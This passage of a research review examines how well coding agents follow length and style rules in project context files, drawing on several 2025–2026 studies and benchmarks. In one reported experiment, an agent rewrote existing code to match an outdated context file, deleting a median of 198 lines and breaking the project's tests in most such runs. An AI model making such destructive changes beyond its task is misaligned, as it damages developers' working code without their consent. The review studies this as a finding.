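### The missing test of a line limit

Other papers cover related topics but don't measure compliance with a line limit. The benchmark *CIFE* (2025) covers developers' requirements for style and modularity, and *A Hierarchical and Evolvable Benchmark for Fine-Grained Code Instruction Following* (2025) sorts requirements for code into 27 types. *Self-Evolving Coding Rules for AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes a search for rules that make an agent's code shorter while keeping enough of it correct. It treats brevity as a score to improve, so cutting a function from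 400 lines to 300 would count as progress even if the developer's limit were 40. *On Stable Long-Form Generation* (2026) includes a task in which models must write a given number of Python functions. On the harder version, all models did much worse once the number went above 100, but the task measures the number of functions and the total output length, not the length of each function.

The best available starting point is therefore Harness-IF's pass rate of 79 to 83% for related groups of rules, and about 72% for rules that go against a model's habits. Harness-IF gives one verdict per rule in each run, so these figures are not per-function compliance rates. If its rules included a limit of 40 source lines per function, a single long function would fail that rule for the whole run, and an 80% pass rate would mean that 80% of runs had no violations.

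The share of functions that comply would usually be much higher than the share of runs that do. If 80% of runs have no violations and each run has 40 functions that comply independently, 99.4% of functions comply, though the figure would be lower if violations cluster in certain runs. So an agent that scores 80% on a benchmark like this may well be more reliable than one that scores 95% when functions are counted individually.

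It is hard to predict how compliance with a real line limit would compare with 80%. A line limit could be easier to follow than the average rule because it is one clear number, most functions satisfy it anyway, and an agent can count lines with a command. Models have also improved since these tests. But the agent has to keep to the limit in every function, and later edits can push a compliant function over it. The functions a model normally writes would also exceed a limit of 15 lines far more often than a limit of 100.

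A team can measure the effect of a function-length limit directly by borrowing the withheld-rule design from Harness-IF. It would run the same tasks with and without the limit, several times each, and count the functions over 40 lines in both sets of sessions. If the sessions without the limit produced 50 long functions and the sessions with it produced 10, the instruction prevented about 80% of the violations.

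The comparison should use the number of long functions rather than the percentage of functions that comply, because adding short helpers raises that percentage even when a long function remains.

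## How often written rules show up in real projects' code

Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, studied rules that developers had written for their own projects, whereas benchmarks use rules and tasks chosen by researchers. They took 621 versions of context files from 268 GitHub repositories and linked each version to the commits (saved sets of changes) that agents made while it was in place. The 6,541 commits were made by GitHub Copilot, Claude Code and OpenAI Codex, and the typical commit changed one file.

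The commits come from AIDev, a public collection of agents' work on GitHub. Its data ends on 30 July 2025 (Arabat and Sayagh, 2026, *Toward Instructions-as-Code*), so the results describe agents that are well over a year old.

### Which instructions the researchers could test

Voria and colleagues had a language model extract 14,902 candidate instructions from the files and apply three criteria. An instruction had to be stated directly (explicit), ask for something concrete that an agent could do (actionable), and be possible to check from the files in a commit (observable). "Run the linter" is explicit and actionable but not observable, because the changed files don't show whether the agent ran it.

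| Stage | Instructions left | Share of candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 14,902 | 100% |
| Explicit | 10,324 | 69.3% |
| Also actionable | 8,726 | 58.6% |
| Also observable | 6,552 | 44.0% |
| With an accepted checking script | 4,123 | 27.7% |
| Tested on at least one commit | 2,053 | 13.8% |

The model was least reliable on the third criterion, observability. When the first author checked 84 of the context files by hand, the model's decisions on this criterion were right 85% of the time, and most of its errors were accepting instructions that nobody could check. The author labeled only 27.7% of the instructions in that sample as meeting all three criteria, so the true number is probably well below 6,552.

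A limit of 40 source lines per function would meet all three criteria, but "small, focused functions" probably wouldn't, because the researchers designed their prompt to exclude vague statements.

Each of the 6,552 instructions needed its own script, so a second language model wrote ten candidate scripts and ten tests for each instruction. Each test was a pair of made-up commits, one that followed the instruction and one that broke it. For a 40-line limit, one commit might add a 30-line function and the other a 60-line function.

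The researchers ran every script on every test. They accepted the best script if it passed at least two tests and at least one other script passed 60% or more of the same tests. This is a low bar, since a script could fail eight of its ten tests and still qualify. In an earlier pilot run, they required exact agreement between scripts, but this left almost no instructions with an accepted script. Even under the looser rule, 2,429 instructions had no accepted script, including 1,006 for which no script passed any test.

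The last step was to find the commits relevant to each instruction, meaning those that changed a file of the right type. A rule about Python code, for example, applied to any commit that changed a `.py` file. About half of the instructions with scripts had no relevant commits. The other 2,053 produced 18,594 checks.

### Mostly all or nothing

For each instruction, Voria and colleagues calculated a compliance rate, the share of relevant commits in which agents followed it. The average was 59.8%, but only 8.3% of instructions had a rate strictly between 0% and 100%. The rate was 100% for 54.4% of instructions and 0% for 37.3%.

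Small samples explain some of this, but not all of it. The median instruction had three relevant commits, and 540 instructions had just one, so their rate could only be 0% or 100%. But if agents had followed every instruction 60% of the time, independently in each commit, 28% of instructions with three relevant commits would have a rate of exactly 0% or 100% (0.6³ + 0.4³), as would 9% of those with five. The actual share was 87.3% among instructions with at least three relevant commits and 86.2% among those with at least five.

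So 59.8% is a poor forecast for any single rule. If the agent ignores a new rule in the first few commits, the developer has some reason to expect it to keep ignoring that rule. If the agent follows the rule, the developer has still learned little about the other rules in the file.

Compliance also varied by subject:

| Category | Instructions tested | Mean compliance | Median compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
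| Implementation details | 1,022 | 63.6% | 100% |
| Quality | 37 | 63.5% | 100% |
| Documentation | 340 | 60.2% | 100% |
| Testing | 270 | 49.2% | 37.5% |
| Architecture | 40 | 38.2% | 0% |
| Development process | 50 | 34.0% | 0% |

Most of these differences are uncertain. The full data has 18 categories, which makes 153 pairs to compare, so some pairs would look different by chance alone. After the researchers corrected for this, four pairs still differed significantly. Only one of them, implementation details against testing, still did when they dropped instructions with fewer than three or five relevant commits. Architecture's low figure was not significantly different from the other categories' after the correction. The differences involving development process disappeared when the instructions with few commits were dropped, partly because only 14 of its 50 instructions remained.

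Voria and colleagues report no result for any size rule. A limit on function length would most likely fall under implementation details, the category that covers code style, so that category's 63.6% is the nearest figure. A rule about splitting up files might instead count as architecture. The researchers have released their scripts and compliance data, so someone could pick out any instructions about length and calculate a rate for them.

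Copilot had the highest mean compliance at 66.0%, followed by Claude Code at 52.2% and Codex at 51.2%. The gap between Copilot and Claude Code is small in statistical terms but remained under the stricter checks. The gap between Copilot and Codex disappeared under those checks, and only 117 of the tested instructions came from Codex projects. Even the gap between Copilot and Claude Code may have little to do with the agents themselves, because the researchers didn't adjust for differences in instruction types, projects or programming languages.

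### How far to trust the scripts

One of the researchers read a sample of 94 accepted scripts and found that 67 (71.3%) checked what the instruction required, while the other 27 checked something else.

As a rough calculation, suppose 71.3% of the tested instructions had correct scripts. For the overall mean to be 59.8%, those instructions would have to average about 44% if every faulty script reported full compliance, or about 84% if every faulty script reported none. Neither extreme is likely, but the range is too wide to compare 59.8% closely with benchmark pass rates.

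Some known errors raise measured compliance and others lower it. One that raises it is that scripts tended to look for a violation and report compliance if they found none. When the researchers ran the accepted scripts on a commit with no relevant files, 62.3% of them reported compliance. Filtering commits by file type removes many of these passes but not all, since a commit can change a Python file that has nothing to do with the rule.

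Many of the sampled scripts turned an example in the context file into a requirement. This was the most common fault, and it lowers measured compliance. If a file said to split long functions "as in `parse_rows`", a script like this might fail every commit without a function of that name. Voria and colleagues describe their non-compliance figure as a floor because of the empty passes, but they also acknowledge that they can't tell which error is larger, so it is hard to treat the figure as a floor.

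Faulty scripts may also exaggerate the split between rules agents always follow and rules they never follow. A script that requires a particular function name will fail nearly every commit, and one that can't detect a violation will pass every commit, whatever the agent does.

### What whole-file checks mean for a size limit

The scripts received the full text of each changed file before and after the commit, but no list of the lines that changed. According to Voria and colleagues, the scripts therefore in effect tested rules about what an agent adds or changes on the final state of the file, and could count violations that were there before the commit against the agent.

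Size limits are especially prone to this problem. With a limit of 400 lines per file, a two-line bug fix in a 900-line file counts as a violation, and so does cutting that file to 600 lines. If most of a project's work happens in that file, the limit could be counted among the rules that agents "never" follow, even if every new file they create is short.

The opposite can happen in a project with no long files, where agents could double every file from 100 lines to 200 and still score 100%. In both projects, the score depends more on the existing code than on how the agents responded to the rule.

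Old violations appear to be common. The first version of *ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) used language models to turn the context files of 723 repositories into 46,316 checks and ran them on each repository's entire code, whoever had written it. Violations turned up in 24% of all the checks and in 32% of those that concerned source code. At least one check failed in 81% of the repositories. Some of the failures were probably false alarms, because Sharma's system interprets ambiguous rules strictly. But the repositories came from the same collection of context files that Voria and colleagues used, so the agents in their study probably often edited files that already broke a rule.

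The scripts had the earlier version of each file, so they could have checked a rule that compares the two versions, such as "if a file is already over the limit, don't make it longer", more fairly than a rule that only sets a maximum length.

### Why a match doesn't show that the rule worked

Even a perfect script would show only that the code matches the rule, not that the rule caused the match. Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues had already noticed such matches in a study of context files' contents. One example was csm-sentinel, the project whose AGENTS.md asks for "small, focused functions". They compared that file with a later commit and found that the agent had used the indentation, logging style and upper-case constants the file called for. They concluded that instructions "directly govern" the structure and style of agents' code, but they didn't check whether the functions were small.

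The agent might well have written the same code without the file. For example, the upper-case names in the published excerpt are environment variables (settings that a program reads from the system it runs on), which programmers usually write in capitals. Voria and colleagues acknowledge the same problem on a larger scale, because they never saw what the agents would have done without a given instruction. Harness-IF could test this by withholding a rule, but a commit history shows only what happened with the instruction in place.

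Sometimes a rule describes code that already exists. Claude Code and Codex both have an `/init` command that drafts a context file from the existing project. Zarzycki found signs of such a generator in 15.8% of projects' instructions, and 17.7% of the projects had created their instructions in a commit that carried an AI tool's marker. If a generated file has a rule about short functions because the project's functions are already short, an agent that imitates the surrounding code will write short functions whether or not the rule has any effect.

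Code can also match a written rule because of other parts of the workflow. If a project's automatic checks reject functions over 40 lines, an agent may write a 90-line function, see the check fail and split the function before it commits. The commit then complies because of the check rather than the written rule.

Comparing code from before and after a project adds a rule is more informative, though it doesn't remove these problems. Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues did this for four-space indentation in two projects. In a copy of rsyslog, a logging program, the share of lines in Claude Code's commits that broke the rule fell from 60.8% to 11.0%. In the other project, a game that used Copilot, the share fell from 20.2% to 7.6%. However, the rsyslog comparison includes only 342 lines from before the rule, and the researchers caution that two cases can't establish causality.

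In rsyslog, the written rule, the surrounding code and the tools all moved toward four-space indentation, and any of these changes could have reduced the violations. An older style guide required tabs and warned that other code would fail the project's automatic tests, so some of the earlier "violations" may have been an agent correctly following the old rule. The project later proposed reformatting all its code with four spaces, partly because AI tools often struggled to produce tab-indented code. Gerhards's commit *style*, which changed only whitespace and layout, applied the new format to C source files with an automatic formatter. The project's agent instructions also describe running that formatter.

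A larger before-and-after comparison found that adding an instruction file had no consistent effect on how often developers accepted agents' changes. Arabat and Sayagh examined 15,549 pull requests (proposed sets of changes) by agents in 148 projects, before and after each project added its first instruction file. The share accepted rose by at least a fifth in 27.7% of the projects and fell by at least a fifth in 26.4%. Some of this is probably noise, because a project needed only five pull requests before and five after to qualify, and with five, one extra acceptance raises the rate by 20 percentage points. The study also didn't measure whether agents followed the instructions, and developers accept or reject changes for many reasons besides style.

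Experiments can isolate the effect of a context file because the researcher changes only one thing. When Xu and Wu tested agents with outdated context files, about 4% of the agents' choices matched the existing code. Adding one sentence meant to make the agents follow that code raised the share to 91.4%. Without the sentence, Codex CLI rewrote existing code to fit the file in 20 of 80 runs. Text in a context file can therefore strongly affect what an agent writes, at least for conventions as definite as the ones they tested.

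A team that has only its own commit history can roughly estimate a rule's effect by comparing the agent with its human developers. Suppose that after the team adds a 40-line limit to AGENTS.md, the share of the agent's new functions that exceed it falls from 12% to 5%. If the share for functions written by people falls from 10% to 9% over the same period, general changes in the project may explain about one point of the agent's seven-point drop, and the rule might explain the other six. If the human share also falls by seven points, a new linter or a code cleanup is a more likely cause than the rule. The comparison works best if the agent's model and the kind of work it does stay the same, and if the team counts only newly added functions, so that old code doesn't affect the result.

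## Where to put the rule, how to word it and how long it lasts

*Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) tested a rule that no model would follow by accident. The rule, placed in a context file, required Claude Code to begin the body of every new or changed function with the comment `// @tracked`, supposedly for an internal audit system. Over 1,650 sessions the agent wrote or changed 16,050 functions, and a program checked the first line of each.

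None of the 1,669 functions written in sessions without a context file had the comment, so the rule caused the comment wherever it appeared. The experiment shows how placement, task and session length affect whether an agent follows a rule that applies to every function, but it didn't measure function length.

### Placement in the context file

Most sessions used the model Sonnet 4.6, which Anthropic has since replaced, on a small website template written in TypeScript. McMillan varied four things about the context file:

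| What varied | Settings | Functions with the comment |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the file | 25, 100, 250 or 500 lines | 60.0%, 65.2%, 67.7%, 64.0% |
| Position of the rule in a 250-line file | Line 2, 63, 128, 187 or 250 | 67.7%, 63.2%, 64.0%, 64.0%, 61.8% |
| Number of files | CLAUDE.md alone; with AGENTS.md; with AGENTS.md and two files in subfolders | 67.7%, 68.2%, 61.7% |
| Contradicting rule in AGENTS.md | Absent or present | 63.7%, 64.1% |

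None of these differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. That could mean the variables have no effect or the experiment was too small to detect one, so McMillan also calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit "no effect" and "some effect". The data favored no effect by about 19 to 1 for the contradiction and 10 to 1 for file length. The file-length analysis tested for a steady rise or fall, so it doesn't rule out a modest peak at medium lengths.

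Position and the number of files have no such support. The experiment's results suggest that either one is unlikely to make a difference of more than about 6 percentage points, but it could make a smaller one. Rules at the top of the file did best and those at the bottom did worst, so putting a size rule near the top takes no extra work and might help slightly. Zhong and colleagues found that models followed rules in the middle of a list less reliably than those at the beginning or end, though they tested lists of up to five rules in a single prompt, not context files.

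The contradiction was also indirect. AGENTS.md allowed comments only above functions, never inside them, but it didn't mention `// @tracked`. The equivalent for a size limit might be an instruction elsewhere to keep related logic together. An instruction that explicitly allowed long functions could have a larger effect.

A team therefore has little reason to shorten a typical context file just to make a size rule work. Such files are well within the range of lengths McMillan tested, though files of several thousand lines are outside it.

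### The task mattered more

Compliance varied much more between tasks than between file layouts:

| Task | Average functions per session | Functions with the comment |
|---|---|---|
| Add a health-check endpoint | 1.0 | 82.6% |
| Add a reusable button | 1.2 | 84.4% |
| Add a login system | 16.0 | 72.7% |
| Restructure an existing sidebar | 17.5 | 45.1% |
| Build an analytics dashboard | 15.0 | 71.3% |

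The sidebar and dashboard tasks involved similar numbers of functions, but their rates differed by 26.2 points. The sidebar was the only task that consisted mainly of changing existing code. This single pair of tasks can't show that changing code caused the gap, because the two also differed in subject, number of files and kind of function. If it did, size rules would work less well when an agent edits old, overgrown functions, where they matter a great deal.

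The model and project mattered too. With the same context file, compliance was 12.8 points lower for Opus 4.6 than for Sonnet 4.6, and 11 points lower on a larger project. Opus 4.7 reached 82.0% compliance, but it ran on a newer version of Claude Code with extra reasoning turned on, and in some sessions it asked a question instead of writing code.

These rates are per function, and compliance is much lower when measured per session. Of the 1,150 Sonnet sessions on the template that had a context file, 394 had no omissions. Given their compliance rates, the two short tasks must account for at least 378 of those, so at most 16 of the 690 sessions on the three longer tasks, or about 2%, were fully compliant.

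### How compliance changed within a session

McMillan also looked at the order in which the agent wrote its functions. On average, each further function had about 5.6% lower odds of containing the comment. Odds are the probability of compliance divided by the probability of non-compliance, so a rate of 95% means odds of 19 to 1. The odds ratio was 0.944, which gives this formula for the odds after *n* more functions:

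$$\text{odds}_n = \text{odds}_0 \times 0.944^n$$

Suppose an agent starts a session with 95% compliance and the average trend holds. After 15 more functions, the odds of compliance fall from 19 to 1 to about 8 to 1 (19 × 0.944¹⁵), or 89%. If the functions are independent, the chance that all 16 comply is about 28%, compared with 44% if compliance stayed at 95%.

The decline varied a lot between tasks, however. The login task had no overall trend, while the odds ratio was 0.955 for the sidebar and 0.831 for the dashboard. At the dashboard's rate, the agent in the example would fall from 95% to about 54%. The decline was also uneven within sessions. In sessions with at least one omission, the first typically came at the fourth function, but 55% of the later functions still had the comment.

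Compliance rose again late in long sessions, mostly because the agent was writing different kinds of files by then. In the dashboard task, compliance in component files (reusable pieces of a page) fell from 98% in the first three functions to 14% after the fifteenth, while it stayed high in files for whole pages and layouts. The order of the functions wasn't random, so part of the decline may come from what agents tend to write late in a task, not from the rule's effect weakening.

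McMillan noticed this pattern while analyzing the data, so it is less certain than one the study was designed to test. But it went in the same direction with Opus 4.6 and on the larger project.

A long history doesn't always weaken a rule. Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*, stated sixteen project rules once and then gave an agent up to 96 unrelated tasks, one at a time. In all seven trials the agent kept to every rule, even with about 140,000 tokens of history. So the distance between the rule and the code probably doesn't explain McMillan's decline on its own. Benchmarks have also found declines across successive feature requests, but in those benchmarks the project and the list of rules also grow.

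### Why a size limit is harder than a marker

Adding a `// @tracked` comment is about as simple as a coding rule can be. The comment is always the same text in the same place, and the model can write it before deciding anything else about the function. Keeping a function under 40 lines is harder, because the model has to estimate how long the code will be, decide where to divide it and keep track of the length through later edits.

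Older results with simpler tests fit this. Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025), in *When Instructions Multiply*, gave GPT-4o 500 short Python problems with one style rule at a time:

| Rule | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Include a license notice | 100% |
| Give each function a docstring | 100% |
| Keep lines to 79 characters | 86.8% |
| Use variable names of at least three characters | 79.4% |

Rules about length and counting were also among the hardest to follow in their writing tasks. The order of difficulty is more useful here than the percentages, because GPT-4o dates from 2024 and current models are much stronger.

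A size limit can still have a higher compliance rate than the marker, because most functions are short anyway. The limit is probably harder to follow for functions that would otherwise have been too long.

### When the existing code disagrees

In a repository full of long functions, a written rule to keep functions short conflicts with the existing code. Mohammadi and colleagues tested this kind of conflict with other rules, such as how to store money and dates. In all 39 trials, the agent followed the written standard on every contested decision, even when the standard required the worse practice and the code used the better one.

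They then compared three conditions, with ten trials of each. Agents wrote the better form in 100% of decisions when a written standard asked for it, in 33% when only the existing code showed it, and in 0% when the standard asked for the worse form. If the same is true of size, short functions in the existing code won't reliably lead an agent to write short ones, and an outdated limit of 150 lines could be worse than no limit.

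Xu and Wu studied the same problem in more detail. They built 40 small Python projects in which the code consistently used one convention and the context file specified another. The projects covered 16 kinds of choice, such as `print` or logging. Each option was sometimes in the code and sometimes in the context file, so that a model's bias toward one option wouldn't favor either source. Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 and Codex CLI with GPT-6 Sol each added a feature to every project four times, twice with an extra sentence in the user's personal context file and twice without it, for a total of 320 runs.

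Without the sentence, 90.1% of the agents' choices followed the outdated context file. Claude Code usually followed the file even though its final reply pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs. Codex CLI mentioned the conflict in only 2 of 80. In 20 runs, Codex CLI rewrote existing code to fit the file. It removed a median of 198 lines, and the project's original tests failed afterward in 17 of those runs.

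The extra sentence told agents that when documentation and code disagree, they should "follow the conventions used in the existing code" and report each inconsistency. With it, agents followed the code in most of their choices, none rewrote existing modules, and the tests passed in every run.

These results are somewhat encouraging for a repository full of long functions, because they suggest that old code won't simply override a definite limit in the context file. But a size limit differs from a rule about `print` in two ways. An agent that prints a message has to choose between `print` and logging, whereas it can exceed a size limit without ever deciding how long the function should be. In this respect a size limit is more like McMillan's marker, which agents often left out. A size limit can also require restructuring, which a rule about `print` doesn't, as when an agent has to add a step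 to a 200-line function under a 40-line limit.

The results also point to two risks. An agent might split long functions unrelated to its task and break them, as Codex CLI did with other conventions. Adopting Xu and Wu's sentence could also weaken a size limit, because an agent might take existing long functions as the convention to follow. The size rule should therefore say which code it covers and that it applies even where existing functions are longer.

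### A number or an adjective

No experiment here compares "small functions" with "functions of at most 40 lines", so the case for a number is indirect. Reviewers disagree about how long is too long, and an agent has even less to judge by. "Small" is vague in the same way as a project rule described in *ZORO* (2026), a paper on helping agents follow rules. The rule required example pages for the "default and key variants" of each visual component, without saying what a key variant was. *ZORO* reports that the agent made one default page and stopped.

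Voria and colleagues recommend that each rule state one concrete behavior as a command, without qualifiers such as "if needed". They base this on how hard it was to turn real context files into checks, not on a test of different wordings.

### Commands, reasons, conditions and prohibitions

*Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?* (Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues, 2026) did test different wordings. It used four versions of a rule requiring a Python version of McMillan's marker comment, placed as the last line of the context file in 86 tasks from 10 real repositories. The direct version told the agent to add the comment to every function it added or modified. The second also gave a reason, the third began with "If you add or modify a Python function", and the fourth said never to add or modify a function without the comment. A session passed only if every relevant function had the marker.

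| Harness and model | Direct | With a reason | Conditional | Prohibition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 5 | 78.0% | 77.2% | 64.2% | 70.7% |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 5 | 71.6% | 49.4% | 35.6% | 17.3% |
| qwen-code, gpt-oss-120b | 6.7% | 20.4% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| qwen-code, Qwen3-Coder-Next | 1.3% | 0.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

The conditional version did significantly worse than the direct one in the first three rows. In the last row, compliance was too low for the wording to matter. Tsuchida and colleagues suggest that the agent must first judge whether the condition applies, which gives it an extra chance to overlook the rule. Giving a reason made no difference for Opus 5, lowered compliance by 22 points for Sonnet 5 and raised it by 14 for gpt-oss-120b.

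Each style had only one wording, so some of these differences may come from the wording rather than the style. This is especially likely for the prohibition, which was an awkward double negative ("never" and "without"). "No function may exceed 40 lines" is simpler and might do better. The safest choice for a size rule is still a direct command without an "if".

The verb can matter too. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) tested this outside programming, using regulations with different levels of enforcement. With no enforcement, Grok complied in 100% of trials when the rule was worded as what the regulator "expects", 8% when it was what the regulator "recommends" and 0% when it was what the regulator "encourages". GPT-OSS complied every time with all seven verbs tested. Each figure comes from only 25 trials, and following a regulation is a different kind of decision from structuring code.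 Even so, "prefer small functions" can be read as optional, and a firmer verb is no harder to write.

### An instruction or an example

An example can show an agent what a well-divided program looks like. Bohr (2025) compared examples with instructions in *Show and Tell*, using 160 sessions with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Every session was for the same Python program, which reads data files and calculates statistics. The system prompt was either empty, a request for "the minimum code that works", two short Python functions as examples, or both the request and the examples. Bohr then asked the model to improve the program's readability, maintainability and error handling.

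| System prompt | Tokens in first version | Functions per file | Tokens per function | Tokens added in revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 2,560 | 3.17 | about 810 | 266 |
| Instructions | 1,113 | 1.99 | about 560 | 175 |
| Examples | 2,036 | 4.41 | about 460 | 268 |
| Both | 759 | 2.21 | about 340 | 126 |

The fourth column is the average program length divided by the average number of functions. It is only a rough guide to function size, because it includes comments and code outside functions and assumes one file per program.

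Instructions shortened the program far more than examples did, but they also led the model to write fewer functions. With examples, it wrote more functions than with the empty prompt. Asking only for minimal code is therefore not a reliable way to get small functions, since a model can write a short program by putting everything in one or two functions. Neither the instructions nor the examples mentioned a function length, so a size limit might have changed the structure more.

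Bohr concludes that instructions continue to restrain a program's growth during revision but examples don't, because the programs written from examples gained as many tokens as those written from an empty prompt. This conclusion depends on how growth is measured. As a share of the first version, the program grew by 10% with an empty prompt, 13% with examples, 16% with instructions and 17% with both. If the revision required a fixed amount of new code, the number of tokens added is a better measure, but those figures don't clearly show that instructions limited growth. The study covers only one model, one program and one revision.

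The results support writing a size rule as a limit plus a short example of a function that delegates its steps to helper functions. The limit sets the maximum length, and the example shows how the developer wants code divided.

### Forceful or persuasive phrasing

Some developers write rules in capitals, threaten consequences or appeal to the model's pride. *Do Influence Tactics Matter?* (Deaconu, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested eight kinds of persuasion, including praise, an offer of credit, an appeal to official policy and two versions of pressure. The study put each one before programming tasks and compared the results with those from a neutral request. Five open-weight models produced about 123,000 answers to contest problems and 57,000 fixes for bugs in real projects.

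On the contest problems, pressure led to fewer correct answers and more security warnings than the neutral request, though the effects were small. Persuasion had no overall effect on source lines or cyclomatic complexity in either set of tasks. In the bug fixes, the model wrote more source lines than it did with the neutral request when the pressure prompt said someone was watching it and warned of "very negative consequences".

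Deaconu and colleagues applied pressure to the whole task, not to a rule about length, and they tested no commercial models. Their results give no reason to expect threats to make code shorter, but they also don't show that a capitalized "MUST" in a size rule would backfire. Xu and Wu's results suggest that emphasis isn't essential. Claude Code introduces context files with capitalized commands and Codex CLI doesn't, yet Codex CLI followed the outdated file more often (93.9% of choices against 86.4%). The two harnesses used different models, which could also explain the difference.

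### A sample size rule

The earlier sample rule ended with an "if" about functions and files already over the limit. The evidence on wording favors a version without it, and the evidence on existing code calls for a clearer scope:

> Keep every function you add or change to at most 40 source lines, and every file to at most 400. Count signatures and nested functions, but not blank lines, comments or docstrings. Follow these limits even where the existing code has longer functions. The only exceptions are `tests/`, `src/generated/`, and functions and files already over the limit, which must not get longer. Leave functions alone unless your task requires changing them.
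>
> Divide long functions into steps, like this:
>
> ```python
> def import_customers(path):
>     rows = read_rows(path)
>     customers = build_customers(rows)
>     save_customers(customers)
> ```

The support for these choices varies, and none of it comes from a direct test of a size limit:

| Choice | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A number instead of "small" | Reviewers' own cutoffs ranged from 17 to 34 lines; *ZORO* shows an agent doing the least a vague rule allowed | No comparison of a number with an adjective |
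| A direct command, with no "if" or "prefer" | Tsuchida and colleagues found lower compliance with a conditional rule | One marker, with one wording per style |
| No reason given | A reason helped one model and hurt another | The best choice depends on the model |
| Priority over existing code | Xu and Wu found that a stated order of priority largely decided which convention agents followed | Choices between two conventions, not lengths |
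| Untouched functions left alone | Codex CLI broke tests in 17 of 20 rewrites | Happened with only one of two agents |
| A short code example | Bohr's examples led to more functions per file | One model and one program |
| No threats or persuasion | Deaconu and colleagues found no reduction in source lines | Pressure applied to the task, not to a rule |
| Placement near the top of the context file | McMillan's highest rate for position was at line 2 | Difference not statistically significant |

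A team that shares one context file among several agents should test the wording with each one. In the experiment by Tsuchida and colleagues, dropping the reason from the rule would have raised Sonnet 5's compliance from 49.4% to 71.6% and lowered gpt-oss-120b's from 20.4% to 6.7%.

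## What quality prompts did to function size as programs grew

McMillan and Tsuchida's team both measured compliance within single sessions, but many programs grow over months as an agent returns to the same code to add features. SlopCodeBench, a benchmark led by Gabriel Orlanski of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, tests this kind of growth. It also compares a basic prompt with prompts that ask for well-structured code. This seems to be the closest anyone has come to testing a size rule over the life of a program, but none of the prompts sets a numeric size limit, and the main measure combines a function's length with its complexity.

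### Extending the same program

The benchmark divides 36 problems into 196 checkpoints. According to Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench*, which describes the benchmark and ranks models on it, each checkpoint gives the agent a new specification for a program it has already started. One problem begins with a tool that searches Python files for exact text or simple patterns. The second checkpoint adds JavaScript and C++, the third adds patterns that match the structure of the code, and later ones add automatic fixes and more languages.

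The specifications describe only what a user of the program would see, such as its commands and output format. The agent decides how to divide the code into functions and files, and must extend that code at the next checkpoint. It never sees the tests or the quality scores. Between checkpoints the benchmark keeps the code but clears the agent's session, so the agent starts again with the prompt, the new specification and its existing code.

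In the developers' evaluation of 15 agents, the best one passed 14.8% of checkpoints, and no agent solved any problem from beginning to end. Most of the programs scored for quality therefore had faults.

### How structural erosion works

The developers wanted to measure how far a program's logic piles up in a few overgrown functions. They first give each function a complexity mass, which is its cyclomatic complexity (CC) multiplied by the square root of its source lines:

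$$\text{mass}(f) = \text{CC}(f) \times \sqrt{\text{SLOC}(f)}$$

Structural erosion is the share of the program's total mass that sits in functions with a complexity above 10:

$$\text{erosion} = \frac{\sum_{f:\ \text{CC}(f) > 10} \text{mass}(f)}{\sum_{f} \text{mass}(f)}$$

Suppose the spreadsheet importer has one large function with a complexity of 12 and 64 source lines, plus ten helpers with a complexity of 2 and 16 source lines each. The large function has a mass of 12 × 8 = 96. Each helper has a mass of 2 × 4 = 8, so the ten together have a mass of 80. Erosion is 96 / 176, or about 55%.

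If the agent splits the large function into two, with complexities of 7 and 6, erosion falls to zero because no function is above 10. The program still has the same 11 decision points, with 6 in one function and 5 in the other. (The complexities add up to 13 because the formula adds one for each function.)

This measure depends more on complexity than on length. Cutting the large function from 64 lines to 36 without removing a decision would lower erosion only from 55% to 47%. A 400-line function with a complexity of 8 wouldn't count as eroded at all, though it would exceed almost any size limit. Adding ten more small helpers would lower erosion to about 38% even if the agent never touched the large function, because the score also depends on the rest of the program. File length doesn't affect erosion.

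A high erosion score therefore means that a program has large, tangled functions, but a low one doesn't guarantee that its functions are short.

### Growth without quality instructions

The benchmark's main results come from runs with a very short prompt, with an instruction to implement a program that fully solves the specification, followed by "That is all you need to do." Erosion rose over the course of a problem in 77% of these runs.

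The `main()` function in Claude Opus 4.7's solution to forge, a problem that calls for a command-line program for managing computing resources, shows how this happens. At the first checkpoint, the function had 38 lines and a complexity of 13. It used `argparse`, Python's standard module for reading command-line options, and then called a separate function for each command. Its complexity rose at every later checkpoint, and by the eighth it had 240 lines and a complexity of 92.

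The agent had replaced `argparse` with a hand-written loop that had two branches for each of seven options, one for `--name value` and one for `--name=value`. It never wrote a shared helper. The function became about six times as long, and its complexity mass grew about 18-fold.

An earlier version of the benchmark, with 20 problems, had a more extreme case. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a `main()` for a circuit simulator that grew from 84 lines to 1,099 over eight checkpoints. Across all runs in that version, the average number of functions with a complexity above 10 rose from about 4 to 37 as the programs grew, so the problem was usually not limited to one function.

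People's code also has large functions, but less of its complexity is in them. Agents' programs had an average erosion of 0.68, compared with 0.34 for 473 open-source Python repositories that people maintain. The human projects also got worse less often and by smaller amounts. For the earlier version, the developers followed 20 of these projects through their commit histories. Erosion had risen in 55% of them, compared with 79% of the agents' runs.

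The developers acknowledge that this comparison is rough, because the repositories differ from the benchmark programs in purpose, age and development process. A mature library may have thousands of small functions that dilute its few large ones, while a command-line tool has fewer functions, and its branches can easily collect in `main()`. To measure how much of the gap comes from the agents, people would have to solve the same 36 problems.

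### What the "anti-slop" prompt changed

The developers then repeated the benchmark with a prompt they call "anti-slop". It forbids god functions, meaning functions that do too much, and tells the agent to group related functions into files. It also forbids wordy code, excessive error handling and unnecessary abstractions. The prompt resembles guidance a developer might put in a context file, but its instructions conflict, because it also discourages "a ton of helper methods", which an agent would need to break up a god function.

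Erosion still fell considerably:

| Model | Average erosion, basic prompt | Average erosion, anti-slop prompt | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.3 Codex | 0.64 | 0.42 | 34% |
| GPT 5.4 | 0.51 | 0.28 | 45% |
| GPT 5.5 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 57% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.73 | 0.51 | 31% |

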